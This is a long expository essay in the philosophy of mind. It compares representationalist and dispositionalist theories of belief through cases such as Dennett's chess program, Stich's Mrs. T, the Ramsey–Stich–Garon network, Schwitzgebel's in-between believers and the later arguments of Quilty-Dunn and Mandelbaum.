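In a review of Fodor's book, reprinted in 1978, Daniel Dennett reported a conversation with the designer of a chess-playing program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early". The tendency was a by-product of other calculations. Dennett saw no reason to expect human beliefs to correspond any more directly to what goes on in the brain.

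Dennett also pointed out in 1978 that his audience would not be surprised to hear that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though the thought had probably never occurred to them. It seems natural to say that they already believed it. But it is hard to suppose that each of them had stored a sentence about zebras and overcoats, and if they had, they would presumably have needed other sentences about zebras and hats, and giraffes and overcoats.

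These objections differ because the belief about zebras had no effect until Dennett mentioned it, whereas the program played in accordance with the rule about the queen, and the rule seemed to explain its moves.

### Fodor's reply

Fodor agreed that some attitudes have no matching stored sentence, but argued that science rarely fits everyday categories exactly. Chemists say that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, though the water in the Charles River is far from pure. They treat pure water as the core case and the river as a derivative one. A theory of belief may do the same, provided it has a principled way to identify the core cases.

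Fodor held that a thought is a core case if it is an episode in a mental process. If having a thought is a step in somebody's reasoning, that person must have a representation with that content. A system must explicitly represent its data, but it need not explicitly represent its program, since it can follow a rule without representing it. The chess program never consults a rule about its queen, so it needs no sentence stating one. But it calculates from positions on the board, so it must represent those.

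Fodor also argued that some rules can't be explicit. Lewis Carroll had made a similar point in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. If Ann's mind could infer Q from P and "if P then Q" only by consulting a further sentence that said this inference was allowed, it would need another sentence telling it how to apply that one, and so on without end. Her mind must therefore be able to follow some rules without consulting a sentence that states them. Similarly, a computer that had all its rules written down and none built in would do nothing when switched on.

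This is a good answer to the chess example. Fodor said his theory would be "simply false" if a thought took part in someone's reasoning and nothing in the person represented its content. His answer therefore does not dismiss every awkward case as derivative.

Fodor's answer about tacit beliefs is less satisfactory. He proposed that a person with a merely dispositional belief is disposed to form the mental sentence when the occasion arises. He suggested that her beliefs of this kind are whatever follows from her explicit beliefs by rules of inference she accepts. Dennett's audience, for example, presumably had beliefs about animals and clothing from which they could work out the answer about zebras. But on this account, someone who accepts the basic principles of arithmetic already believes every theorem that can be proved from them, including some she would reject if asked. Fodor could count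 only the conclusions she would reach quickly and easily, but he would then be defining tacit beliefs by what she is disposed to conclude, much as a dispositionalist does. He thought a little vagueness here did no harm, because a merely dispositional belief causes nothing. Dispositionalists have since returned to the problem, arguing from the billions of beliefs a person would have to store.

There are also representations that nobody would call beliefs. Fodor imagined a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by reading instructions from a book and passing orders to assistants who each control one small movement. Real mental processes may well involve many such instructions, but the person doesn't believe them, any more than she believes the signals that control her digestion. Aydede's explanation is that the person herself must stand in the belief relation to a sentence. It isn't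 enough for some part of her nervous system to use the sentence.

### Mrs. T

Stephen Stich raised a different difficulty in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book. Mrs. T, who worked for his family when he was a child, had been deeply shocked as a young woman by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory. A few weeks before she died, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was.

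Stich asks us to suppose that her illness erased most of her mental sentences but left MCKINLEY WAS ASSASSINATED and her powers of reasoning intact. If somebody had restored her other beliefs, the sentence would have combined with them as it used to. So a theory that identifies a belief by what its sentence could cause implies that she still believed that McKinley was assassinated. Almost everyone Stich asked said she did not.

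A dispositionalist can easily explain their answer, because Mrs. T no longer had most of the dispositions that go with the belief, such as a tendency to be surprised on hearing that McKinley was coming to dinner. A representationalist might question Stich's supposition, since Mrs. T may have kept only a string of English words, as one may remember a line of a song in a foreign language, and lost the mental sentence that the words once expressed. Nobody knew enough about her brain to say, and Stich did not want to rest his case on people's intuitions alone.

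### A network that learned sixteen sentences

In the 1980s many researchers began to model the mind with artificial neural networks, an approach known as connectionism. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argued that if human memory works like certain of these networks, beliefs do not exist.

They began with what they took to be the common-sense view, that beliefs are separate items, each of which has a content and can act as a cause independently of the others. For example, a man may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the fridge. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying,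 we assume that he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and that there is usually a right answer about which he used.

Many psychological models of memory fit this view. In one type, each proposition has its own node in a diagram, with links to the concepts it involves. A node can be deleted without changing the rest.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that stores information differently. It had sixteen input units, four "hidden" units in the middle, and one output unit. They gave it ten true sentences, such as "dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "fish have legs". Each sentence was coded as eight digits for the animal and eight for what it was said to have, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Each digit turned one input unit on or off. Each hidden unit added up the weighted signals from the inputs, plus a number of its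 own called a bias, and used the total to set the signal it sent to the output unit. The output unit calculated its own value in the same way. A value close to 1 counted as "true" and one close to 0 as "false". A standard training procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

A network of this design has only 68 connections and five biases, and no separate group of them stores "dogs have fur". The four input units that are on for "dogs" are also on when the question is whether dogs have fins, and the four that are on for "fur" are also on for "cats have fur". All the signals pass through the same four hidden units. The weights that help produce the right answer about dogs and fur therefore also help produce the answers about dogs and fins and about cats and fur, so changing them to remove one sentence would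 probably disturb others.

Ramsey and colleagues also trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra sentence. Both networks had the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers could find no shared feature of their weights that a scientist could use to pick out all the networks with this information.

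If Clouseau's memory works in this way, it makes no sense to ask whether he used his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train, since every weight plays some part in every answer. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that nothing in him would fit the common-sense description of a belief. Beliefs would then be like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and whose existence they later rejected altogether rather than revising their account of it. The argument also counts directly against Fodor, because in such a system thoughts would take part in reasoning without any separate representation of what they are about.

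The conclusion was conditional, and they thought it was too early to say whether human memory works like this. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn, critics of connectionism, to accept the conditional and count it as one more reason to reject such models.

### Replies to the argument from networks

Some critics said that the network was too small and simple to be a model of human memory. It did more than store a list of sentences, since it gave the right answers to "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not among its training sentences. But a person can learn where the car keys are by being told once, whereas this network would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues answered that they had not claimed that human memory works this way. This is fair, but their argument then gives no reason to doubt that people have beliefs until somebody shows that human memory does work like the network.

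Another reply is that the network may store each sentence separately in some way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, and yet one can delete that sentence and leave the others untouched. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one. (Researchers have since searched for something similar inside large language models.)

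Several people suggested looking at the activity of the hidden units instead of the weights. When the network receives "dogs have fur", the four units take on a particular pattern of activity, which might be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence, whereas a standing belief, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, may last for years.

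Ned Block and Frank Jackson each suggested, roughly, that the belief is the network's disposition to produce that pattern. The network has that disposition even when the pattern is absent. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last, but objected that they are not separate causes. They all depend on the same weights, so one can't say that the disposition concerning the hotel contributed to Clouseau's inference and the one concerning the train did not.

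Other philosophers questioned whether common sense implies anything about how the mind is built. Radu Bogdan argued that everyday talk about beliefs is a practice for gathering and sharing information about other people, and does not presuppose any particular design of the mind. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, observed that quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary ideas about tables and chairs, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables or chairs. Egan's comparison shows that a science can leave beliefs out without showing that there are none, but it does not answer the claim that networks and beliefs are incompatible. Bogdan's argument would answer that claim if it is right, but he would still have to explain why it seems so natural to ask which of Clouseau's beliefs led him to his conclusion.

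Dispositionalists can accept everything that Ramsey and colleagues say about the network without giving up beliefs, since they never held that a belief was a separate part of anything. But they also need to explain what it is for Clouseau to rely on one belief and not another. They might say that he relied on the fact about the hotel if he would not have suspected the butler without it. Another example in the 1990 paper shows why this test fails. Alice goes to her office because she wants to talk to her research assistant. She also wants to send some e-mail, which plays no part in her decision but would have been enough to take her there if she had not wanted to see the assistant. Her wish to see the assistant therefore fails the test, even though it was her reason for going.

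A dispositionalist could look for further differences, such as what Alice was thinking about as she set out, or whether she would have turned back on hearing that the assistant was ill. Or he could deny that there is always a fact about which reason a person acted on. People with two good reasons for doing something often can't say which one they acted on, although there may still be a fact that they don't know.

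## Schwitzgebel's account and in-between belief, 2001 to 2016

Schwitzgebel thinks that people are often somewhere between believing something and not believing it. He introduced the idea in *In-Between Believing* (2001), where he argued that it is sometimes not quite accurate to say either that a person believes P or that she fails to believe it. The view that beliefs are stored sentences naturally suggests instead that she either has the belief or lacks it, because a given sentence is either in her memory or not. Schwitzgebel suggested that a dispositional account like Ryle's could make sense of in-between cases, and he worked out the account in a 2002 paper.

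### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel uses "stereotype" to mean a cluster of properties that people are apt to associate with a thing. Tigers are stereotypically striped and four-legged, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. The stereotype of a character trait consists of dispositions. A hot-tempered man gets angry at small provocations, takes a long time to cool off after a fight, and quickly gets frustrated when he can't have his way. Schwitzgebel thinks that being hot-tempered is just a matter of fitting this description, and that belief works in much the same way.

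Schwitzgebel defines believing P as matching the dispositional stereotype for believing P "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive dispositions. Some dispositions combine these kinds. For example, a woman who can't find the beer she expected may search the fridge anxiously, which involves both behaviour and feeling.

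No one could write out the whole stereotype for a belief. A belief can also have a stereotype even if no one has thought of that belief before. Presumably no one has ever believed that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, but we can easily say some of what a person who believed it would do and expect.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for believing P. The best candidate for a sufficient one is perhaps the disposition to say P silently to oneself and feel that it is true. But people sometimes have this feeling about a sentence they don't really understand, or when they are deceiving themselves. Whether someone believes P depends on how many of the dispositions they have and how central those are to the stereotype. Someone who has them all believes P, someone who has none does not, and there are many possibilities in between.

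How close the match has to be depends on why we are asking. Suppose a child studying for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620. She remembers the sentence but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We can say she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 if we want to know how she will do on a quiz about dates, but we would hesitate to say so if we want to know whether she will conclude that Europeans landed there. Schwitzgebel adds that the child's state of mind is the same in both cases, and only the best way to describe it changes.

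He uses the same idea to answer an objection based on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet exactly like ours except that a different chemical compound, "twater", takes the place of water. Wayne lives on Earth and his exact duplicate, Dwayne, lives on Twin Earth. Many philosophers say that Wayne has beliefs about water and Dwayne has beliefs about twater, though both use the word "water". This looks like a problem for dispositionalists, since exact duplicates would seem to have the same dispositions. Schwitzgebel replies that some dispositions involve a person's past or surroundings. For example, only Wayne is disposed to regard water as the stuff that Wayne drank as a child. Whether this difference matters depends on the context. If Wayne and Dwayne were engineers at water-treatment plants and changed places, Wayne's colleagues could reasonably say that Dwayne had the same opinions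 about water treatment as Wayne.

People's stereotypes may also differ slightly, so two observers could disagree about whether a man believes P and each be right by their own standards. Schwitzgebel doesn't find this worrying, because the observers could still agree about all the man's dispositions. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, accepts the three kinds of disposition but denies that each belief has its own stereotype. He thinks that when we talk about someone's beliefs and desires, we are describing all her dispositions at once. This fits Chisholm's point that a belief leads to action only in combination with other attitudes, but it makes any one belief's contribution harder to specify.

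### Joe and his beer

Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he is so stingy he won't offer it to a thirsty guest or even admit to having any. Schwitzgebel says that failing to behave as a believer typically would doesn't count against the belief at all if the person has an excuse, as Joe does.

Physical incapacity and a threat from a gunman are also excuses. But suppose a guest asks for a beer and Joe says he has none. If he has understood the question, isn't lying and is under no threat, we would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

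Joe's case shows the appeal of the earlier rule that a failure is excusable if it occurs only in a narrow range of circumstances. When he is merely being stingy, he still thinks that there is beer in the fridge, and he will act normally once the guest has gone. When he sincerely says that he has none, we expect other failures too. For example, he might buy more beer on the way home.

But to apply the rule, we have to estimate how widely Joe will depart from the stereotype and decide how much those departures matter for our purposes. Schwitzgebel doubts that any explicit rule could make these judgments. Some cases also have no clear answer. If Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a kind of beer, his mistake only partly excuses telling a guest that he has no beer.

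There must be some limits on what counts as an excuse, or a dispositionalist could defend any claim about what a person believes by excusing all the evidence against it. Schwitzgebel suggests, roughly, that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. Since some failures will then have no excuse, he concludes that there will be in-between cases, in which a person has many of the dispositions that go with believing P but lacks others without excuse.

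### Four in-between cases

One of Schwitzgebel's earliest examples is a person who slowly forgets someone's name over a lifetime. He gives a similar example about his own old telephone number in Berkeley. Soon after he moved away, he could recite it easily. Later he had to make an effort, and later still he needed a prompt. He expected that he would eventually only be able to pick it out of a list, and then not even that. There seems to be no moment at which he stopped believing that this was his number.

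In another example, Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch, she criticizes a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. But when Adam comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back.

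Schwitzgebel's most discussed example is in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and argues for it sincerely and often. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of term. She is more surprised by a good comment from a black student than by an equally good one from a white or Asian student, and her bias affects her marking. If she helps choose an office manager, a black applicant has to do more than a white one to convince her that he is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it, but she can't always be on her guard.

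The same paper describes a man who reads in an email that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he'll have to go another way. On each of the next two mornings, he drives towards the bridge as usual and remembers the email only when he gets there. He also forgets to leave extra time for the journey, and he gets his wife to pick up the dry cleaning, although his new route goes past the shop.

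Schwitzgebel thinks we could know everything about Geraldine and still have no correct yes-or-no answer to whether she believes that Adam smokes, so the difficulty in these cases isn't that we can't discover what the person believes. Geraldine's state also differs from being unsure. Someone who is unsure who will win an election may be about 60 per cent confident in one candidate all week, whereas Geraldine is confident of one thing at lunch and of the opposite at two in the morning. Juliet needn't be unsure either, since she might bet on racial equality at long odds.

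People still want a definite answer. Schwitzgebel compares Geraldine with someone who loves ice cream on some days and detests it on others, for no apparent reason. We feel that this person must either "really" like ice cream or not. He thinks we feel this way because we rely on the stereotypes in dealing with one another, so we expect people to fit them and even pressure them somewhat to do so.

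In 2002, Schwitzgebel presented the in-between cases as a difficulty for representationalism. By 2010 he was arguing that every leading theory should allow for them. A stored sentence, for example, might play only part of the role that representationalists require of a belief. He now blamed the "belief box" metaphor, rather than the theory, for suggesting that every sentence is either in or out. This is fairer to the representationalists, but it also means that the mere existence of in-between cases is little reason to prefer dispositionalism.

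### What does Juliet believe?

Aaron Zimmerman argued in 2007 that people like Juliet believe what they say. It would be strange to call her ignorant of the facts about race and intelligence, or to argue with her further, since she has already accepted the arguments. Schwitzgebel agrees that some of the ways we treat people who hold racist beliefs would be out of place here, but says others would not. We can criticise Juliet for her biased assumptions about particular students. We can praise her for judging the evidence well, but hardly for having deep egalitarian convictions. A black student advising another about whether to take her course can fairly say that she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people.

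In 2008, Tamar Gendler reached the same verdict as Zimmerman and attributed the racist reactions to what she called an alief, an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. Aliefs are typically automatic and emotional, and they don't depend on reasoning. In one of her examples, a man stands trembling on a glass floor high above the ground. He believes that the floor will hold him, but he has an alief that it won't. On Gendler's view, Juliet similarly has an egalitarian belief and a racist alief. Gendler denies that aliefs are beliefs mainly because beliefs are supposed to change when the evidence changes, whereas aliefs change only when habits do.

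In his 2008 draft of the paper, Schwitzgebel replies that Gendler exaggerates the difference. Habits often respond to evidence. When he started parking in a new place, he soon began to walk in the right direction when he left the office. Considered opinions don't always respond to evidence, and Juliet's view of racial equality may owe something to her liberal politics. He agrees that the man on the glass floor believes it is solid, because the man departs from the stereotype in only a few ways. Juliet's bias is much more extensive and affects her judgments about who wrote a good essay and who would make a good manager. It seems artificial to say that this has nothing to do with what she believes.

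Mandelbaum has a further objection to alief. If an alief is only a habit, it doesn't explain much, and if it is a mental state with a content that guides action, it is hard to see how it differs from a belief. Gendler could reply that beliefs and aliefs differ in how readily they respond to reasons. That would make the difference one of degree, unless a sharp boundary separates states that respond to reasons from states that don't.

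David Hunter (2009) took the opposite view to Zimmerman's. He would say Juliet's reactions show that she believes black people are less intelligent, but that the belief is "alienated" because she thinks it false and wishes she didn't have it. This verdict is puzzling because Hunter is a dispositionalist, who holds that to believe P is to be disposed to act and react as if P were true. But arguing for racial equality and being shocked by racist remarks are also actions and reactions, and Juliet is disposed to do both.

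Darrell Rowbottom (2007) suggests that some people like Juliet switch between the two beliefs. This doesn't settle what she believes while mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor intelligence. It also doesn't allow for moments when she notices herself having a racist reaction and sincerely disagrees with it at the same time.

Brie Gertler seems to favour saying that Juliet has both beliefs at once. Schwitzgebel objects that this is confusing unless we also explain in which respects she acts like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't. Once we have explained that, he thinks, saying that she has two contradictory beliefs adds nothing. On his account she can't fully have both beliefs, because nobody could fully match both stereotypes. A person can't be generally disposed to expect less of black students and also generally disposed not to.

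Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is in between believing and not believing. We can simply answer "yes" if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, or "no" for the student choosing a course, but a careful description has to list her dispositions. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Its owner can lend it to a child who wants to play games, and warn a friend who wants to print her dissertation, without deciding whether it is stable in general.

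Schwitzgebel also has a practical reason for his view. If we identify beliefs with what we sincerely say, we can easily assume that we live by them. He uses himself as an example: he sincerely says that his family matters more than his work, but he leaves early for the office, comes home late and thinks about philosophy on holiday. His wife can reasonably ask whether he believes what he says. He developed this argument in a later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, and acknowledges that it is about which concept of belief would be good for us to use.

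### Fragmentation

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton was roughly parallel to a nearby railway. He also believed that one ran north–south and the other east–west. These three beliefs can't all be true. In a 1982 paper, Lewis argued that his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him on different occasions, so he never drew on all three at once.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use this idea to defend representationalism against Schwitzgebel's cases. They think people keep their beliefs in several stores, so a process may have access to one store and not another. On this view, Juliet uses an egalitarian belief from one store in speech and conscious planning, while a racist belief in another influences her more automatic behaviour. Geraldine believes both that Adam smokes marijuana and that he doesn't, even while she is busy with a client's accounts and isn't thinking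 about him, because both representations are still in her memory.

The driver still has the belief that the bridge is closed, but he fails to retrieve it when he sets out. In the case of the forgotten name, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish losing a representation from losing access to it. Access comes in degrees. A person may be able to use a memory easily or with difficulty, with or without a prompt, and for some tasks but not others. A man who can't recall a name but recognises it when he hears it still has the representation. If he can do neither, we would need further tests to tell whether he has lost it.

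They agree that everyday talk about belief breaks down in these cases, but they don't think it follows that there is no fact about what the person believes. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, makes the related point that Schwitzgebel's examples are of several types and that representationalists have a different explanation for each. This seems right, since the label "in between" covers both a driver who doesn't retrieve a memory in time and a professor with a lasting bias, and these cases don't have much in common psychologically.

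Schwitzgebel can answer that he never offered the label as an explanation. He recommends first describing the person's dispositions and then investigating why she has some and lacks others. Separate stores might turn out to be the reason. The two sides disagree about whether Juliet's beliefs are the stored items or the pattern of behaviour and feeling those items produce. Some dispositionalists, including Robert Stalnaker, also accept fragmentation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that a dispositionalist who calls beliefs fragmented only redescribes the inconsistent behaviour, because he has no stores to explain it with.

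But representationalists could explain any inconsistent behavior by inventing a new store, so they need evidence, apart from Juliet's inconsistency, that her bias comes from a belief and not from something simpler.

### Evidence about implicit attitudes

Psychologists have tests that seem to detect milder forms of Juliet's bias in real people. In the best known, the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts faces and words by pressing one of two keys. Someone with Juliet's bias should do worse when dark-skinned faces share a key with positive words than when they share one with negative words. Many psychologists attributed this effect to a mental association, like the one that makes people think of pepper when they hear "salt". Such an association is not a belief, since it doesn't represent anything as true.

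Mandelbaum disputed this explanation in *Attitude, Inference, Association* (2016), arguing that implicit attitudes have the structure of propositions. If they were mere associations, one could change them only by repeatedly pairing things or keeping them apart, and a good argument should have no more effect than a bad one. He cited an experiment by Pablo Briñol, Richard Petty and Michael McCaslin, in which students read either strong or weak arguments for hiring more black professors. Both messages connected black professors with something good, but the strong arguments improved students' scores on an implicit test more. He also cited evidence that people form a favourable implicit attitude to a stranger when they learn that he is disliked by someone they dislike. If the attitude were a mere association, connecting the stranger with two negative things should have made it less favourable.

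These findings are hard to reconcile with Gendler's account of alief, which suggests that implicit attitudes never respond to reasons. But they don't show that implicit attitudes respond as fully as ordinary beliefs do. Alex Madva replied that implicit attitudes are often insensitive to the logical form of what people learn, so adding "not" to a statement may have little effect on them. If he is right, implicit attitudes have some features of belief and lack others, roughly as Schwitzgebel would have predicted.

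Researchers have also studied how much implicit bias affects what people do. In 2009, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues pooled 122 research reports and found an average correlation of about 0.27 between scores on the Implicit Association Test and people's behaviour, judgments and bodily responses, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues looked only at studies of race and ethnicity and found a correlation of about 0.15. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues reviewed nearly 500 experiments and found little sign that changing people's scores on implicit tests changed their behaviour.

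A person with a biased score may therefore be quite unlike Juliet, whose bias affects her marking, her teaching and her conversations with cashiers. If someone departs from the egalitarian stereotype only by responding a fraction of a second late at a keyboard, a dispositionalist should say that she believes in racial equality. Schwitzgebel warned that a test score alone may not justify calling a person racist in the way that Juliet is. His argument requires only that someone like Juliet be possible, so the weak correlations don't refute it, but they give us less reason to think that many people are like her.

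### What ordinary people say

Schwitzgebel holds that the stereotypes typically come from folk psychology, the understanding of minds that people use in everyday life. In his view, to have an attitude is mainly to be disposed to interact with the world in ways that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of that attitude. Experiments on when people ascribe beliefs could therefore show that he has described the stereotypes wrongly.

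The forgetful driver might say afterwards "I knew the bridge was closed" or "I forgot the bridge was closed". Most philosophers hold that one can't know something without believing it. Schwitzgebel thinks the driver knows the bridge is closed but doesn't fully believe it, and that Juliet likewise knows the races are equally intelligent without fully believing it. He suggests that knowledge may be more like a capacity and belief more like a tendency. A juggler who can juggle six balls knows how to do it, even if she usually drops them.

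In 2008, Blake Myers-Schulz reported a survey in which most of the undergraduates he asked agreed that someone can know something without believing it. He and Schwitzgebel then tested five stories, including versions of the driver and the prejudiced professor, and published the results in 2013. In each story, more people said that the character knew the fact than said that she believed it. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied that the participants had probably taken "believe" to mean having the thought in mind at that moment. When Rose and Schaffer made clear that they were asking about standing belief, most people ascribed it to the character.

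Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri published a more direct challenge in 2014, *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*. They asked people about patients with delusions, such as a man who insists that an impostor has replaced his wife. Such patients often don't act or feel as one would expect if they believed what they say. The man may not call the police, for example, or look for his wife. Many philosophers had concluded that such delusions are not beliefs, or not typical ones. In five studies, participants generally regarded them as ordinary beliefs, apparently because they gave great weight to what the patients repeatedly said.

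If this result is right and applies to other cases, sincere assertion is more central to the stereotype than Schwitzgebel supposed, and Juliet is closer to believing in racial equality than he says. His definition could still be right, because it leaves the weight of each disposition to folk psychology. His verdict on Juliet would be harder to defend as a description of the ordinary concept, though he could still recommend it on practical grounds. But the result may not apply to Juliet, because a person with a delusion is not much like a professor with a bias, and people may be more willing to say that actions matter more than words when the actions harm somebody.

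### Tom's keys

The examples so far suggest that someone can sincerely affirm P without fully believing it. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, argues that someone can also believe P without being disposed to affirm it, even silently. He is arguing against a narrower kind of dispositionalism, which holds that believing P is just being disposed to judge that P if the question comes up. Some philosophers hold this view because they think all mental content comes from conscious experience. A standing belief isn't conscious, so they say it gets its content from the conscious judgment it disposes one to make.

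In Schiller's example, Tom rides an exercise bike at the gym with his office keys in the cupholder. Normally he puts the keys in his pocket when he finishes and walks to his office, but today he sets off without them. He intends to unlock his office door and knows he needs his keys to do it, so he seems to believe they are in his pocket. But if someone asked him whether he had them, he would immediately realise that he had left them at the gym. So Tom believes that he has his keys, though he is disposed to judge that he hasn't.

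Schiller rejects the reply that Tom is only acting out of habit and has no belief about where his keys are, because Tom might also do things that aren't part of his routine, such as deciding to go in by a side door that needs a key, or planning to have the key copied after his snack. If we called all this habit, we would have to say the same on days when Tom really does have his keys, since nothing else in his mind has to be different.

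Another reply is that Tom already believes his keys are at the gym, because he would say so if asked. Schiller points out that this supposed belief has no effect on what Tom does as he walks across campus. It is more natural to say that the question changes his mind. Tom seems to differ from the forgetful driver, who read the email, understood it and decided to take another route. Tom hasn't yet had the thought that his keys are on the bike.

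The example is a good reason to reject the view that belief is only a disposition to judge. Schiller says it is no problem for Schwitzgebel, who also counts dispositions to act and doesn't treat any single disposition as necessary. But it isn't obvious that Schwitzgebel would agree with Schiller that Tom simply believes he has his keys. Tom acts and plans as if he has them but would say "no" if asked whether he did, so Schwitzgebel might well count him as another in-between case.

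## The philosophical arguments of 2017 against dispositionalism

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's paper appeared online in 2017 and in print the following year. Besides defending representationalism against cases like Juliet's and Geraldine's, they argued that dispositionalists can't explain some familiar facts about belief. Beliefs cause people to do things, and they are true or false. A person can believe something about a city under one name but not under another. Whatever one person believes, another can hope or doubt. They argued that representationalists can explain each of these facts, while dispositionalists can only restate them. They also drew on laboratory experiments, but these arguments don't depend on the experiments.

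### What does the causing?

Their argument about causation runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs cause behaviour, and when people draw inferences, beliefs cause other beliefs.
2. A disposition causes nothing by itself. A glass may be fragile for years and break only when something hits it.
3. So if beliefs are dispositions, something else must do the causing. The natural candidate is the basis of the disposition, which is the underlying state that gives an object the disposition.
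4. If the basis of a belief is a state of the brain, it differs so much from case to case that nobody could generalise about it.
5. If the basis is a psychological state, it is a mental representation, and the representationalist was right.

Dispositionalists can accept that a disposition needs a trigger, since they define dispositions that way. Stored representations also need a trigger. The sentence THERE IS BEER IN THE FRIDGE, stored in Joe's memory, has no effect until something, such as a guest's question, leads him to retrieve it.

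Joe and Ann may both believe that there is beer in the fridge, but nobody expects the same neurons to be responsible in both of them. The neural basis of the belief would be a long disjunction of the form "this pattern of neurons, or that one, or a third". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that if this disjunction caused behaviour, it would be hard to see how beliefs could lead to behaviour as predictably as they do.

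But fragility has a disjunctive basis too. A wine glass, an icicle and a dry biscuit break easily for different reasons, and we can still predict that they will break if we drop them, because we only call things fragile if they break easily. A dispositionalist can say that we likewise group believers by what they are disposed to do. In each believer, a particular brain state, not the whole disjunction, causes what that believer does.

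Representations also need a basis in the brain, and Joe's mental sentence about beer presumably involves different neurons from Ann's. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't see this as a problem for representationalism, because they think psychologists can state laws about representations without mentioning neurons. But then a varied neural basis can't in itself be an objection to dispositionalism. They would have to show that there are no useful generalisations about patterns of dispositions.

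A psychological basis also may not have to be a representation of what the person believes. The network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon built gave the right answers, apparently without storing each sentence separately. If human memory worked that way, step 5 would fail. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have reasons to think it doesn't, but their argument is incomplete without those reasons.

### Schwitzgebel's footnote

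Schwitzgebel had answered a version of this objection in a footnote in 2002, because people often raised it in conversation. He does not share Ryle's view that a disposition is nothing more than the truth of a conditional. He thinks it plausible that whenever a believer's dispositions manifest, some underlying state is causally responsible. David Armstrong identified each disposition with its underlying state, and if he was right, dispositions cause their manifestations by definition. Other philosophers think the relation between the two is more complicated, and Schwitzgebel does not take a side.

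He would even let someone identify the belief with the underlying state, provided the state and the pattern of dispositions occur together in every situation the laws of nature permit. Any evidence for one would then be evidence for the other, so he thinks it matters little which one we call the belief.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that no neural state will meet this condition. By their own account, a stored representation wouldn't meet it either. They think Juliet has a representation that the races are equally intelligent, though she lacks many of the usual dispositions. They warn that if the dispositionalist accepts representations as the basis of belief, the debate will start to look verbal. Juliet's case suggests that some real disagreement would remain, because Schwitzgebel would still deny that having the representation is enough for belief.

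Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, defends a dispositional theory of belief but rejects Armstrong's identification of dispositions with their bases, arguing that the two are distinct even in a single object. On his account, to say that something has a disposition is to say that a certain kind of trigger could cause a certain kind of manifestation. The disposition is then a causal property, though it is the trigger that causes the manifestation.

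### Conscientiousness and boiling water

Psychologists often explain behaviour by personality traits, which seem to be dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum therefore consider whether their argument would also show that traits explain nothing. They answer that Barack Obama's conscientiousness is not an item in his mind that interacts with his perceptions to produce his movements. But learning that someone is conscientious does help us understand why he has no credit card debt and predict that he won't leave dirty dishes in the sink, just as knowing that glass is fragile helps us understand why nobody builds cars out of it. They conclude that a psychology of pure dispositions would be informative, but would not explain how behaviour comes about.

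Dispositionalists can accept nearly all of this, since Schwitzgebel compared beliefs to character traits from the start. They only have to deny that a theory of what belief is must also explain how behaviour comes about.

In papers published from 1988, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described how a property can explain an event without causing it. Suppose that the water in a sealed flask boils and the flask cracks. The cause was particular molecules striking the glass at a particular place. But the water's temperature ensured that if those molecules had missed, others would have cracked the flask. Jackson and Pettit called an explanation that cites the temperature a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things will happen while the circuits make them happen. Similarly, Joe's belief may ensure that some state of his brain will take him to the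 fridge when he wants a beer.

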